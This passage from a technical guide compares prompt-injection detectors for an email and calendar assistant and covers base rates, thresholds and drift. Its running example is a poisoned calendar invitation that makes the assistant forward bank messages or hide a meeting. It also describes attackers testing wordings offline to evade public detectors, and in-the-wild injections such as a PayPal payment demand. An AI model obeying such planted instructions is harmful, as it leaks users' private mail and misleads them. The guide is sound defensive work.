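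The rule for combining checks also matters. Rebuff raises an alarm if any check does. It caught 98.1% of attacks with an FPR of 3.4%, although these figures assume the repairs that Gakh and Bahsi proposed. Vigil raises an alarm if its classifier and its store both flag the prompt, or if one of its other checks fires. It caught only 83.8% of attacks but raised no false alarms on the 1,000 harmless prompts. By the rule of three, its true FPR could be as high as 0.3%.

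### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that explains what an injection is. The application adds the user's request and the tool output to the prompt, and reads a verdict or a score from the reply. For the poisoned invitation, the judge would receive "What meetings do I have tomorrow?" along with the calendar entry, so it could recognise that the user never asked to forward anything. A judge needs no training data beyond a few examples for refining the prompt, but it adds a model call for every text it checks.

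Unlike Liu's judges, many others receive only the suspect text. One of these is CourtGuard (Wu and Maslowski, 2025), which is designed to run on an organisation's own computers. It calls a model once to argue that the text is harmless, once to argue that it is an injection, and once to decide based on both arguments. Wu and Maslowski compared it with a single judge on 5,000 attack emails from a public contest and 330 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

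| Model | Attacks caught, single judge | Attacks caught, CourtGuard | FPR, single judge | FPR, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (12B) | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama (8B) | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With Gemma and Llama, the debate reduced false alarms but missed many more attacks. The choice of model mattered more, since the single judge caught from 17% to 96% of attacks with the same prompt, depending on the model. Wu and Maslowski had refined the prompts only on Gemma, which may explain part of the gap. A team that changes its judge's model should expect to rewrite and retest the prompt.

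Judges are also slow, taking up to several seconds on a local machine according to Wu and Maslowski. Their replies may also be unusable. When Gakh and Bahsi ran Rebuff's judge on GPT-3.5, some attacks made it answer "Absolutely sure" instead of giving a score, and Rebuff's software failed with an error. An application should treat a reply it can't parse as an alarm.

### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection gives a separate model a simple task and checks whether the suspect text stops the model from doing it. The application generates a random key and tells the model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. The text passes if the reply contains the key. Otherwise, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, and the application blocks the text.

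An ordinary model makes too many mistakes at this. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, measured FPRs of up to 10% and found that it missed up to 21% of attacks produced by automated optimisation. Their detector, DataSentinel, uses a model that they deliberately trained to be easily distracted. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Pick one task, such as spam detection, for the attacker to inject into texts that belong to other tasks.
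2. Search for a string to put in front of the injected instruction. The string should make the application's model carry out the injected task while the detection model still repeats the key.
3. Adjust the detection model so that it fails to repeat the key after these optimised attacks but still repeats it after clean texts.

The second and third steps work against each other. Let L(key, text) be the detection model's loss, which is low when it repeats the key after reading the text. The attacker's search minimises

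L(key, attacked text) + α × (loss of the application's model on the injected task)

and the training step minimises

−L(key, attacked text) + β × L(key, clean text)

The constants α and β set the balance between the two goals in each line. Training requires a model to stand in for the application's own, but the two can differ, so a vendor can train one detector for many customers.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 35,700 attacked texts from seven language tasks, such as summarising and correcting grammar. The false positive rate was close to zero, and the detector missed at most 7% of any type of attack. It did less well when the attacker's task was the same kind as the user's, for instance when the attacker wanted a spam filter to give a wrong verdict.

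DataSentinel did much worse when Wang and colleagues ran it on questions to a recipe assistant, flagging 37 to 40% of the harmless ones. They suggest that it misclassifies users' ordinary instructions as attacks. It raised no false alarms on two other assistants, but on one of them it missed 50 to 90% of the attacks. User questions are a harsh test because DataSentinel was built to screen data. Still, requests in ordinary email might also keep the model from repeating its key.

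The check took 1.45 seconds per text, nearly thirty times as long as a small classifier. Attackers who know the scheme can also evade it, as *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed, and training doesn't remove this weakness.

### Re-running the agent without the user's request

If an agent would take the same action without knowing what the user asked for, the instruction probably came from somewhere else. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, built a detector on this idea. It works as follows:

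1. After each tool output, the application asks the model for its next step as usual.
2. In parallel, it makes a second call with all the tool outputs so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. The neutral request is to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. It stores every tool call that the second run produces.
4. It turns each tool call from the normal run into a short description and compares its embedding with those of the stored calls. For an email, only the recipient counts. If the similarity exceeds 0.8, it stops the agent before the call runs.

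When the assistant reads the poisoned invitation, the second run follows the invitation's instruction to search for the bank's messages. If the normal run does the same, the calls match and the application stops the agent. If the model ignores the instruction in the normal run and only lists the meetings, the calls don't match and the user gets an answer. A detector that screens the tool output would stop the task in both cases.

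Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent's model. They compared it with a small classifier and a GPT-4o judge that screened the tool outputs. The figures for performance under attack are averages over four attack templates. The FPR is the share of the 97 harmless tasks in which the detector raised an alarm.

| Defence | FPR | Harmless tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
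|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| Small classifier | 61.9% | 38.1% | 21.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.0% | 81.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| MELON | 9.3% | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% |

MELON lets far more tasks finish under attack than the judge does, but this matters little for an application that is rarely attacked. The assistant receives 10 injections a day, so MELON could help at most 10 tasks a day finish. If MELON's loss on harmless tasks carried over from the benchmark, it would cause about 2,500 of the assistant's 20,000 daily tasks to fail. MELON's lower attack success rate is a better reason to consider it.

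MELON's nine false alarms all came from tasks where the user asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that these are real risks, but people do ask mail assistants to do what a colleague's email says. MELON also misses attacks that involve no tool call, so it wouldn't detect an invitation that makes the assistant leave a meeting out of its answer. Of 66 attacks that got past it, 48 worked through the text of the answer.

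The second run roughly doubles the model's API cost. It adds little delay because it runs alongside the first, although the comparison has to wait for the embeddings.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. A detector can read the hidden states or the attention weights, provided the team runs the model itself. Some of these detectors give a score before the model writes anything.

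The signs that an injection is present may differ from the signs that it succeeded. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, by Gupta and Tembey of Operant AI (2026), compared five methods on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. PIShield is a probe on the last token's hidden state that its developers trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has moved from the trusted instruction. The role probe adapts Ye and colleagues' method to check whether outside text registers as coming from the developer. The exposure probe predicts whether the latest tool output contained an injection. The fifth method adapts Anthropic's J-Lens, which translates hidden states into words, to look for words related to attacks. It reads the response as the model writes it, so it can't block an attack in advance.

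Gupta and Tembey gave each model 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, all in the same format. A language model then judged each response and found that Qwen had followed the attacker's instruction in 800 cases and Gemma in 569. The table gives the AUC for each group of attacks against the same harmless texts. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
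|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens detect failed attacks better than successful ones, perhaps because obvious injections are easy for the model to recognise and therefore refuse. The other three methods do the opposite. A high overall score can therefore mislead a team that wants to prevent incidents. PIShield has the best overall AUC on Gemma, at 0.935, but three of the other methods beat it by more than 0.18 on successful attacks against Qwen.

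The successful attacks may also differ in wording from the failed ones. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey added an authoritative-sounding instruction to some failed attacks, which produced 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma. The added instruction can't explain the whole pattern, since it accounts for only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen, where the gaps are just as clear.

None of these comparisons is directly between successful and failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Qin and colleagues that made this comparison. A probe trained to detect injections separated them perfectly from clean texts, but its AUC for distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for a probe trained on attack success. A team that wants to know whether an attack is working needs to label its training data by whether each attack succeeded.

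A team without access to its own model's hidden states could run an open model on the same inputs and read that model's hidden states instead. This could still detect an injection, but the attack may take over one model and not the other.

### Checking against the application's purpose

PVDetector also reads hidden states, but it looks for a conflict with the rules the developer has set for the application. Wang and colleagues built it for narrow assistants, such as one that may only discuss recipes. The team first writes about 30 pairs of questions, each with one question the rules allow ("How to make a cake") and one they forbid, such as a question about recycling. It runs both through the model under the same rules and records the hidden state of the last token at each layer. Averaging the differences gives a direction for each layer:

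v = average of (h for the forbidden question − h for the allowed question)

For a new text, the detector measures how far its hidden state h extends in that direction:

score = (h · v) / |v|

The detector combines the scores from the layers that best separate the two kinds of question and raises an alarm when the combined score exceeds a threshold. It needs no training or attack examples, and the measured delay was 0.11 seconds.

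On the recipe assistant, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of each type of attack, with FPRs between 0.3% and 2.7% across three models. But the test was fairly easy, because Wang and colleagues kept only harmless questions that the assistant had accepted and forbidden ones that it had refused, which removed most borderline cases. They also set the threshold for an FPR of at most 1% on 100 harmless questions, too few to guarantee such a low rate. On a factory-monitoring assistant, the FPR was 3.7%.

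PVDetector's directions depend on the application. When Wang and colleagues used the recipe assistant's directions for a travel planner, the detector missed 24.7% of one type of attack on Llama but almost none on Qwen. All the attacks were in the user's question, so its performance on attacks in tool outputs is unknown. The email and calendar assistant's purpose is also too broad for this method, because searching for messages and forwarding them is part of its job even when an attacker gives the instruction.

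### Delay and cost for one task

Each of the assistant's tasks has five tool outputs, so small delays add up. The times in the table are Wang and colleagues' measurements multiplied by five. Their tests used short prompts, and long emails would take longer.

| Detector | What the team needs | Cost per text | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | Labelled texts, or a downloaded model | 0.05 s | 0.25 s |
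| LLM judge | A prompt and a model | One model call, up to several seconds | Five model calls |
| DataSentinel | Its fine-tuned model | 1.45 s | 7.3 s |
| MELON | A second run of the agent's model, and an embedding model | One model call, in parallel | About twice the API cost |
| Attention Tracker | The model's weights | 1.59 s | 8.0 s |
| PVDetector | The model's weights and 30 pairs of questions | 0.11 s | 0.5 s |

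The cost of a judge depends on the model. If a prompt with its tool output averages 1,500 tokens and the model costs $0.50 per million tokens (both invented figures), judging all 100,000 outputs costs $75 a day.

### Building, downloading or buying

A team that uses a commercial service doesn't have to run a model itself, but the service may not screen the right text. Cloudflare, which filters traffic to websites and applications, offers a detector that scores incoming requests from 1 to 99. A low score means an injection is likely, the reverse of the usual convention. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* recommends starting by logging requests that score below 40, then reviewing them and adjusting the threshold before blocking any. It also suggests combining the score with signs that the sender is a bot.

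The assistant's incoming request, "What meetings do I have tomorrow?", comes from a genuine user. The calendar entry appears only when the assistant calls a tool. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a closer match because it has a separate category for attacks in documents, but its checks on tool responses are still in preview.

Vendors' own accuracy figures help only a little. Wu and Maslowski quote a score of about 92.5% for Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, on its vendor's own benchmark. A single score doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms, and a detector's ranking on one benchmark is a poor guide to its ranking on another. The team should run its own test set through any service before signing a contract.

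Training a detector in-house has the clearest advantage when the application's texts are unusual. Fomin's probe, for instance, raised far fewer false alarms on Enron emails when it was trained on other emails from the same corpus. A team can get much of this benefit by downloading an open classifier and fine-tuning it on its own traffic.

Any outside service also receives the texts it screens, which for the assistant means private mail. Open-source software can also send data to other companies. Rebuff sends texts to an OpenAI model and uses a vector database hosted by Pinecone. Zhu and colleagues' version of MELON sends descriptions of tool calls to OpenAI for embedding. If a vendor already runs the assistant's model, a judge from the same vendor adds no new recipient. Otherwise, the contract should specify how long the service keeps the texts, where it stores them and whether it may train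 on them.

A vendor can also replace its model without telling customers, which could greatly change the detector's performance. In Gakh and Bahsi's test of Rebuff's judge, with the same prompt and a threshold of 0.9, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o cut the FPR from 48.8% to 0%, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 88.5% to 63.8%. A team that saw only the drop in alarms might not realize that the detector was missing more attacks.

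The team can detect changes in the service by sending it the same few hundred test texts every day and comparing the scores. An unchanged classifier gives identical texts practically identical scores, so even a small shift suggests a change. An LLM judge's answers can vary from run to run, so the team first has to know how much they normally vary. With a downloaded model, the team keeps the file and decides when to update it, but it should still check whether updates to the surrounding software change the model. For example, LLM Guard's developers choose its classifier, so upgrading the package can replace it.

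Attackers can download public detectors too. At 0.05 seconds per text, an attacker with a similar GPU can try about 72,000 wordings an hour and send only one that passes. The assistant's team sees none of the failed attempts. Anyone who opens an account with a commercial service may be able to do the same, although the vendor can watch for suspicious testing. With a private detector, the attacker has to experiment on the live application or practise on a substitute. This makes an attack harder, but the team shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

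Staffing is often the deciding factor. Writing a judge's prompt is quick, and Wu and Maslowski refined theirs on just 19 examples. Most of the work is testing and upkeep. For an in-house classifier, someone has to label texts, retrain the model when formats change, keep the server running and respond when it fails. With a commercial service, the vendor handles the server and the retraining, but the team still has to maintain its test set, review alarms and decide what happens when the service is unavailable.

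### A decision table for the assistant

The table applies if the assistant uses a commercial model through an API, its users' mail must not go to any company besides the model provider, and the team has one engineer who can spend a day a week on the detector.

| Situation | Choice | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Texts may not go to another company | Run an open classifier or a local judge | Applies, so a new outside service is ruled out |
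| The agent's model runs behind an API | Rule out methods that read that model's internal activity | Applies, so PVDetector and Attention Tracker are out |
| Users wait for the answer | Screen every output with a small classifier and save slower checks for risky actions | Applies |
| Harmless texts contain many requests | Measure the FPR first, and be wary of known-answer detection | Applies to most email |
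| Users ask the agent to act on instructions in messages | Avoid re-running the agent without the request | Applies, so MELON would stop legitimate tasks |
| The attacker may only want to change the answer | Screen the tool outputs, since there may be no suspicious tool call | Applies to the missing meeting |
| The application's texts are unusual and the team has thousands of labelled examples | Fine-tune an open classifier | Not yet, since the team has few labelled texts |
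| Nobody can maintain a model | Buy a service that accepts tool outputs, and retest it regularly | Doesn't apply, since one engineer has time |

The team should therefore start with an open classifier on its own server. Horizon-Labs and Prompt Guard 2 are sensible candidates because they have low false positive rates on both agent benchmarks, and the team should use its own test set to choose between them. At 0.05 seconds each, classifying 100,000 outputs a day takes about 1.4 hours of GPU time.

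A judge can then check the riskiest actions. Suppose 1,000 tasks a day would send mail to an address the user has never written to. Before each message is sent, the application gives the judge the user's request and the proposed tool call, and the judge checks whether the call follows from the request. At the same hypothetical price, this costs at most about $0.75 a day instead of $75, and only those 1,000 tasks have to wait. If the judge runs at the vendor that already hosts the assistant's model, no other company receives the mail. The judge could catch the forwarded bank messages even if the classifier had missed the invitation.

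The team still depends entirely on the classifier to catch the missing meeting. If both candidates raise too many false alarms on the team's own calendar entries and emails, the engineer's time is best spent labelling those texts and fine-tuning the better one.

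## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

The assistant's team now has an open classifier that scores every tool output. The team still has to choose the score above which the application acts, and what the application does then. Both choices depend on how many alarms will be false, which the team can't tell from the score.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A detector is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that 90% of the texts it scores at about 0.9 contain an injection. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the texts into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of texts that are injections:

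ECE = sum over all bins of (texts in bin / all texts) × |average score − share of injections|

A perfectly calibrated detector has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured ECE on 47,611 texts from four public benchmarks. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) had an ECE of 0.82. Jev, a hosted model trained to produce probabilities for automatic decisions, had an ECE of 0.54, and GPT-5.5 as a judge had 0.22.

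The standard repair is temperature scaling. It divides the classifier's raw output z by a constant T before turning it into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Lan and colleagues chose T on 2,000 separate texts, and Prompt Guard 2's ECE fell to 0.57. But scaling keeps the texts in the same order, so the detector catches the same attacks at any given FPR. Scores also stay on the same side of 0.5, so at that threshold Prompt Guard 2 missed 39,119 of the 41,981 attacks both before and after scaling. The missed attacks' average score rose from 0.01 to 0.29.

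An ECE also depends on the mix of texts. Attacks made up 88% of Lan and colleagues' test, so missed attacks dominated the result. In a test set that is mostly harmless, the ECE can be low even when the detector misses attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) shows that if a detector gives m attacks among N texts a score near zero, those attacks can add at most m/N to the ECE. A Prompt Guard 2 model had an ECE of only 0.06 on a set of 60 scam and misinformation attacks and 778 harmless documents, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.91. In the assistant's traffic, the day's 10 injections could add at most 0.0001, even if the detector gave them all a score of zero.

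Biswas also measured how confident three detectors were about the attacks they missed. He set each threshold to give an FPR of 1% on ordinary prompts and kept it fixed for other kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the average score of the missed attacks was always 0.01 or less. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would therefore catch at most a tenth of them, because if more had scored above 0.1, the average would have been higher than 0.01.

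### How the base rate enters

A score that is well calibrated on a test set can be far too high on live traffic, because injections are much rarer there. Suppose half the texts in the test set are injections, and 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 are injections. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among injections as among harmless texts. The assistant's traffic has 9,999 harmless texts for every injection, so the odds that a text scoring 0.9 is an injection are 9 to 9,999, or about 0.09%.

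The same reasoning, known as Bayes' rule, gives the share of all alarms that are real. With b for the base rate:

share of alarms that are real = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

At a TPR of 80%, the assistant's detector catches 8 of the day's 10 injections. With an FPR of 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless texts, so about 8 in 1,008 alarms (0.8%) are real. With an FPR of 0.1%, there are about 100 false alarms, and 7% of all alarms are real. For half of all alarms to be real, the FPR would have to be 0.008%. By the rule of three, showing that the FPR is that low requires testing the detector on about 37,500 independent harmless texts and getting no false alarms.

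Even a detector that caught all 10 injections would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1% if its FPR were 1%. The calculation above assumes the TPR stays at 80% while the FPR falls tenfold, which requires a better detector. Raising the threshold on the same detector would usually make it miss some of the 8 injections it now catches.

Security teams faced this problem long before language models. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that network intrusion detectors need a very low FPR as well as a high TPR, according to Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). Erbacher thought people still didn't understand how low the FPR had to be.

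Shire and Kim calculated the effect for their DeBERTa detector, which ranks injections above harmless prompts almost perfectly. With 9 harmless prompts for every injection, 89% of its alarms would be real, but with 999, only 7% would be. At the assistant's base rate, about 0.75% would be real.

Teams that assume the precision from their test set will hold in deployment can therefore be far off. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a measured example from outside prompt injection. On two datasets where true cases made up 100% and 82% of the total, an average of 95.5% of a detector's alarms were real. On a third, where true cases made up 10.5%, only 18.3% of its alarms were real, close to the 17.7% expected from Bayes' rule.

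### What scans of the web say about base rates

The assistant's base rate is invented, and a real team needs a source for its own. The best-known evidence comes from two web scans. Both appeared in the same week of April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. It first looked for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether the suspicious text was out of place on the page, and people checked the results. Most pages found by phrase alone were harmless, often research papers or articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make assistants promote a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. Only a small number were attempts to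 steal data. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of pages behind that percentage.

The security company Forcepoint searched live sites for similar phrases. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten verified cases, including one with instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. These cases show that such attacks exist, but we can't calculate a rate from them because Sewani doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint checked.

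*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that 20,350 of 1.2 billion pages in Common Crawl contained a suspicious phrase, and 9,676 of those held a verified injection. Verified injections therefore appeared on one page in 124,000. The pages with verified injections came from only 285 hosts, about 34 each, so one site can shift the count considerably.

None of this gives the base rate for a mailbox. It could be higher than the web figure, because an attacker can email a chosen victim, whereas an injection on a web page works only if an agent visits the page. Phrase searches also miss attacks worded differently, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. But the mailbox rate could also be lower, because many web injections are jokes or advertisements that nobody would bother to email. The web figure is useful mainly for checking how much the result depends on the guessed base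 rate. The table gives the share of alarms that are real at a TPR of 80%.

| Base rate | Injections a day | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 7% | 44% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the assistant) | 10 | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |
| 1 in 124,000 (the web count) | 0.8 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |

At an FPR of 1%, nearly all alarms are false in every row. The team can therefore rule out blocking every flagged text at that setting without knowing the precise base rate, unless a missed attack would do enormous harm.

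To estimate its own base rate, the team has to read alarms, not just count them. The number of false alarms, about 1,000 a day, will vary by around 32 from chance alone, so the 8 real ones can't be detected from the total. If reviewers read a day's alarms and find 8 injections, dividing by the TPR of 80% gives an estimate of 10. This estimate will be too low if the live attacks are harder to detect than those in the test set. The rate can also jump overnight if one attacker sends the same invitation to thousands of users.

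### From flagged texts to blocked tasks

Users notice failed tasks, and a task fails if the detector flags any of its outputs. If a harmless task has n outputs and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − FPR)ⁿ. The rest of the harmless tasks are blocked:

share of harmless tasks blocked = 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

At an FPR of 1%, the assistant's five outputs produce at least one false alarm in 4.9% of tasks, or about 980 of its 20,000 daily tasks. At an FPR of 0.1%, the share is 0.5%, or about 100 tasks.

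Liu measured blocked tasks directly by replaying AgentDojo's 97 tasks without any attack. The tasks average 3.5 outputs each, so the formula can be checked against the measurements.

| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, by formula | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32% | 28.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
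| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

The formula works well for ProtectAI v2 but overestimates the damage for Prompt Guard 1 by 20 points. One reason is that tasks differ in length, so using the average length gives too high a result. Another is that errors cluster. If a detector flags two similar calendar entries in the same task, the second alarm does no further harm.

However the false alarms cluster, at an FPR of 1% the detector blocks between 1% and 5% of the assistant's harmless tasks. The share is 1% when all the alarms fall on the same tasks and 5% when no task has more than one. Clustering does concentrate the harm, so the assistant may never work for someone whose calendar entries all resemble attacks.

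The team can also choose a threshold by starting from the number of blocked tasks it will accept. Suppose that number is 20 a day, or 0.1% of tasks. With five outputs per task, this requires an FPR of about 0.02%. The team would score 50,000 harmless outputs, sort the scores from highest to lowest and set the threshold at the eleventh, so that ten exceed it. It would then check the rate on a separate set, as before. Liu's comparison gives TPRs only at an FPR of 1%, fifty times higher, so it doesn't show what share of injections any detector would catch at 0.02%.

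### Choosing a detector at a low false-positive rate

The detector with the best overall score may be a poor choice when false alarms must be rare. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested this with several families of detector. They trained each on 694 prompts, a mix of jailbreaks, injections and harmless requests, and repeated the training on three random splits of the data. They used another 149 prompts to set each threshold.

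The simplest detector counted words. Others used embeddings or fine-tuned one of two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Some added points from hand-written rules, such as 3.6 points for an order to ignore earlier instructions and 3.1 for a fake role tag. The rules show why a text scored high, which helps whoever reviews the alarm.

Akinrele and Gowda then used three outside test sets. The first combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The second combined injections with harmless prompts from NotInject, which contain words typical of attacks. The third was a general injection benchmark from the company Qualifire. The table compares the detector with the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless texts) with the trained detector that caught the most attacks at an FPR of 1%.

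| Test set | Best by macro-F1 | Its TPR at 1% FPR | Best at 1% FPR | Its TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | RoBERTa with rules | 56% | DeBERTa | 74% |
| HarmBench and Alpaca | DeBERTa | 34% | RoBERTa with rules | 46% |
| Injections and NotInject | Word counts | 23% | DeBERTa | 35% |
| Qualifire | Embeddings with rules | 6% | RoBERTa with rules | 12% |

The two criteria led to different choices of detector every time. The performance of LLM Guard, which Akinrele and Gowda tested without retraining, varied just as much. On Qualifire's benchmark, it beat the trained detectors in their comparison at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, catching 33% of attacks at 5%. On the set with NotInject, it caught no attacks at 1% and 0.3% of them at 5%.

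The figures are uncertain. The NotInject set has 339 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% allows only three false alarms. DeBERTa's TPR of 35% on that set is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Akinrele and Gowda also set the 1% thresholds on the test sets themselves, which makes every detector look better than it is. But these problems affect both columns, and the criteria disagree on all four sets.

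Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration explains the low TPRs, although they didn't measure it. Temperature scaling, one of the repairs they suggest, couldn't raise these TPRs, because the TPRs depend only on how a detector ranks the texts and temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking. The more likely cause is that a few harmless texts score as high as the attacks. Poor calibration might still explain why a threshold that works on one set fails on another.

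Akinrele and Gowda advise choosing a detector by its TPR at a low FPR on the kind of attacks expected, and this advice applies directly to the assistant. The F1 score also depends on the proportion of attacks in the data. Attacks made up 72% of the prompts they used to choose thresholds, so a threshold with the best F1 there suits an application where most prompts are attacks. None of their test sets used tool outputs, so the assistant's team can use their method for choosing a detector but can't rely on their ranking of detectors.

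### Sending doubtful texts to a reviewer

A team could use two thresholds, allowing texts that score below the lower one, blocking those that score above the higher one and sending the rest to a slower reviewer. Lan and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send the reviewer 91.9% of all texts when Prompt Guard 2 (86M) screened them first, and 92.5% when Jev did. The system also wrongly blocked 41 to 46% of harmless texts and took nearly four seconds per text on average.

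The attacks that a classifier misses often score near zero, so a reviewer sees them only when the middle range is widened to include almost everything. The high FPR has a separate cause. Lan and colleagues set the reviewer to miss as few attacks as possible, and at that setting it flagged 98.6% of harmless texts in its tuning data. A less extreme setting would block fewer harmless texts but might never reach the 1% target. These percentages come from a test made up mostly of attacks and would be different in a mailbox, but attacks that score near zero would still be a problem there.

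This supports the earlier plan for the assistant, in which a judge checks every message to a new address, regardless of how the classifier scored the texts that led to it.

### What to do with a flagged text

How low the FPR has to be depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed attack. As an illustration, Lan and colleagues count a false alarm as 1 unit of harm and a missed attack as 100. With these values, blocking at an FPR of 1% causes the assistant's users 1,000 units of harm a day through false alarms and prevents 800 by stopping 8 attacks, so they would be better off without the filter. At an FPR of 0.1%, false alarms cause 100 units of harm, and the filter is clearly worthwhile. If the model would have ignored half the injections anyway, the filter prevents half as much harm. However, a ratio of 100 to 1 may be far too low when a missed attack sends a user's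 bank messages to a stranger and a false alarm only makes a calendar lookup fail.

The application can also respond in ways that make each false alarm cheaper. The last column assumes an FPR of 1%.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | After a true alarm | Harmless tasks affected a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the task | The user gets no answer | The attack stops, but so does the task | About 980 |
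| Strip the flagged text | The answer may be incomplete | The attack stops if the whole instruction is gone | Up to 980 |
| Ask the user | An interruption | The outcome depends on the user | About 980 |
| Remove access to risky tools | The task fails only if it needs those tools | The assistant can't forward mail, but its answer may be wrong | About 49 |
| Log only | None for the user | The attack continues | 0 |

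Blocking also lets anyone who can send an invitation stop the user's calendar lookups for that day by filling the invitation with obvious attack phrases. Stripping limits the disruption if the application screens and removes each event separately. The user in the running example would then hear about two meetings instead of three. The assistant should mention that it left something out, because some attackers want a meeting to disappear without the user noticing.

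Asking the user about each alarm is risky at an FPR of 1%, because there are 125 false alarms for every real one. People who have approved dozens of harmless calendar entries will probably approve the poisoned one too. Asking works better at a lower FPR, or when the question concerns a specific action, such as whether to send three bank messages to an unfamiliar address.

Removing dangerous tools after a flag disrupts few tasks because most tasks don't need them. Suppose a flag stops the assistant from writing to new addresses for the rest of the task. Only 1,000 of its 20,000 tasks (5%) need to do that. If false alarms are spread evenly across tasks, about 49 of the 980 falsely flagged tasks fail and the others finish normally. The restriction has to cover every tool that could send data out, including calendar invitations.

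Logging alone protects no one, but it lets the team count false alarms before they affect users. The team can then respond differently to different scores. In Cloudflare's example rules, a low score means a likely attack. One rule blocks requests that score below 20, and another gives those below 40 a challenge, which is an extra check rather than an outright block.

The assistant's team could use two thresholds in the same way. Above the lower one, set for an FPR of 1%, the assistant can no longer write to new addresses. Above the higher one, set for 0.1%, the application also removes the flagged event or email and reports the removal. This would cause about 49 failed tasks and up to 100 incomplete answers a day. The higher threshold would catch fewer than the 8 injections that the lower one catches, but the restriction on sending would still apply to the others.

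### How drift shows

A threshold set on one sample of traffic may not fit when the traffic changes. A calendar provider may add a field to its records, or a company may start sending a newsletter full of links. Such changes can affect the FPR even when the meaning stays the same. When Liu removed the markup from software documentation files, PIGuard's FPR on them fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. A tool that started adding markup could raise the FPR.

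The clearest sign that a tool's output format has changed is a change in the share of its outputs that the detector flags, so the team should count flags separately for each tool. If each tool averages about 200 false alarms a day, random variation alone will usually leave its daily count between about 170 and 230. Similar texts and weekly routines widen that range, so the team should compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. A jump from 200 to 400 for the calendar tool alone suggests that its format has changed. The team can confirm this by reading a few dozen of the new alarms, and then set a new threshold from recent harmless outputs.

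A change in attacks is much harder to see. If the number of injections tripled from 10 to 30 a day, the detector would raise 16 more true alarms, well within the normal variation in total alarms. If the new attacks got past the detector, the number of alarms wouldn't change. Biswas cites research in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose over several months as attacks evolved.

Reading random unflagged texts won't reveal this either, since only about one in 50,000 contains a missed injection. The team can plant known injections in a test mailbox every day and check whether the detector still catches 80% of them. If the rate fell, that would point to a fault in the detector or a change in the format around the attacks. New attacks can get past a threshold set on old ones without affecting this test, so to find them the team has to rely on users' complaints and on records of what the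 assistant did, such as a message sent to an address nobody recognises.

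## Testing the detector against attackers who adapt

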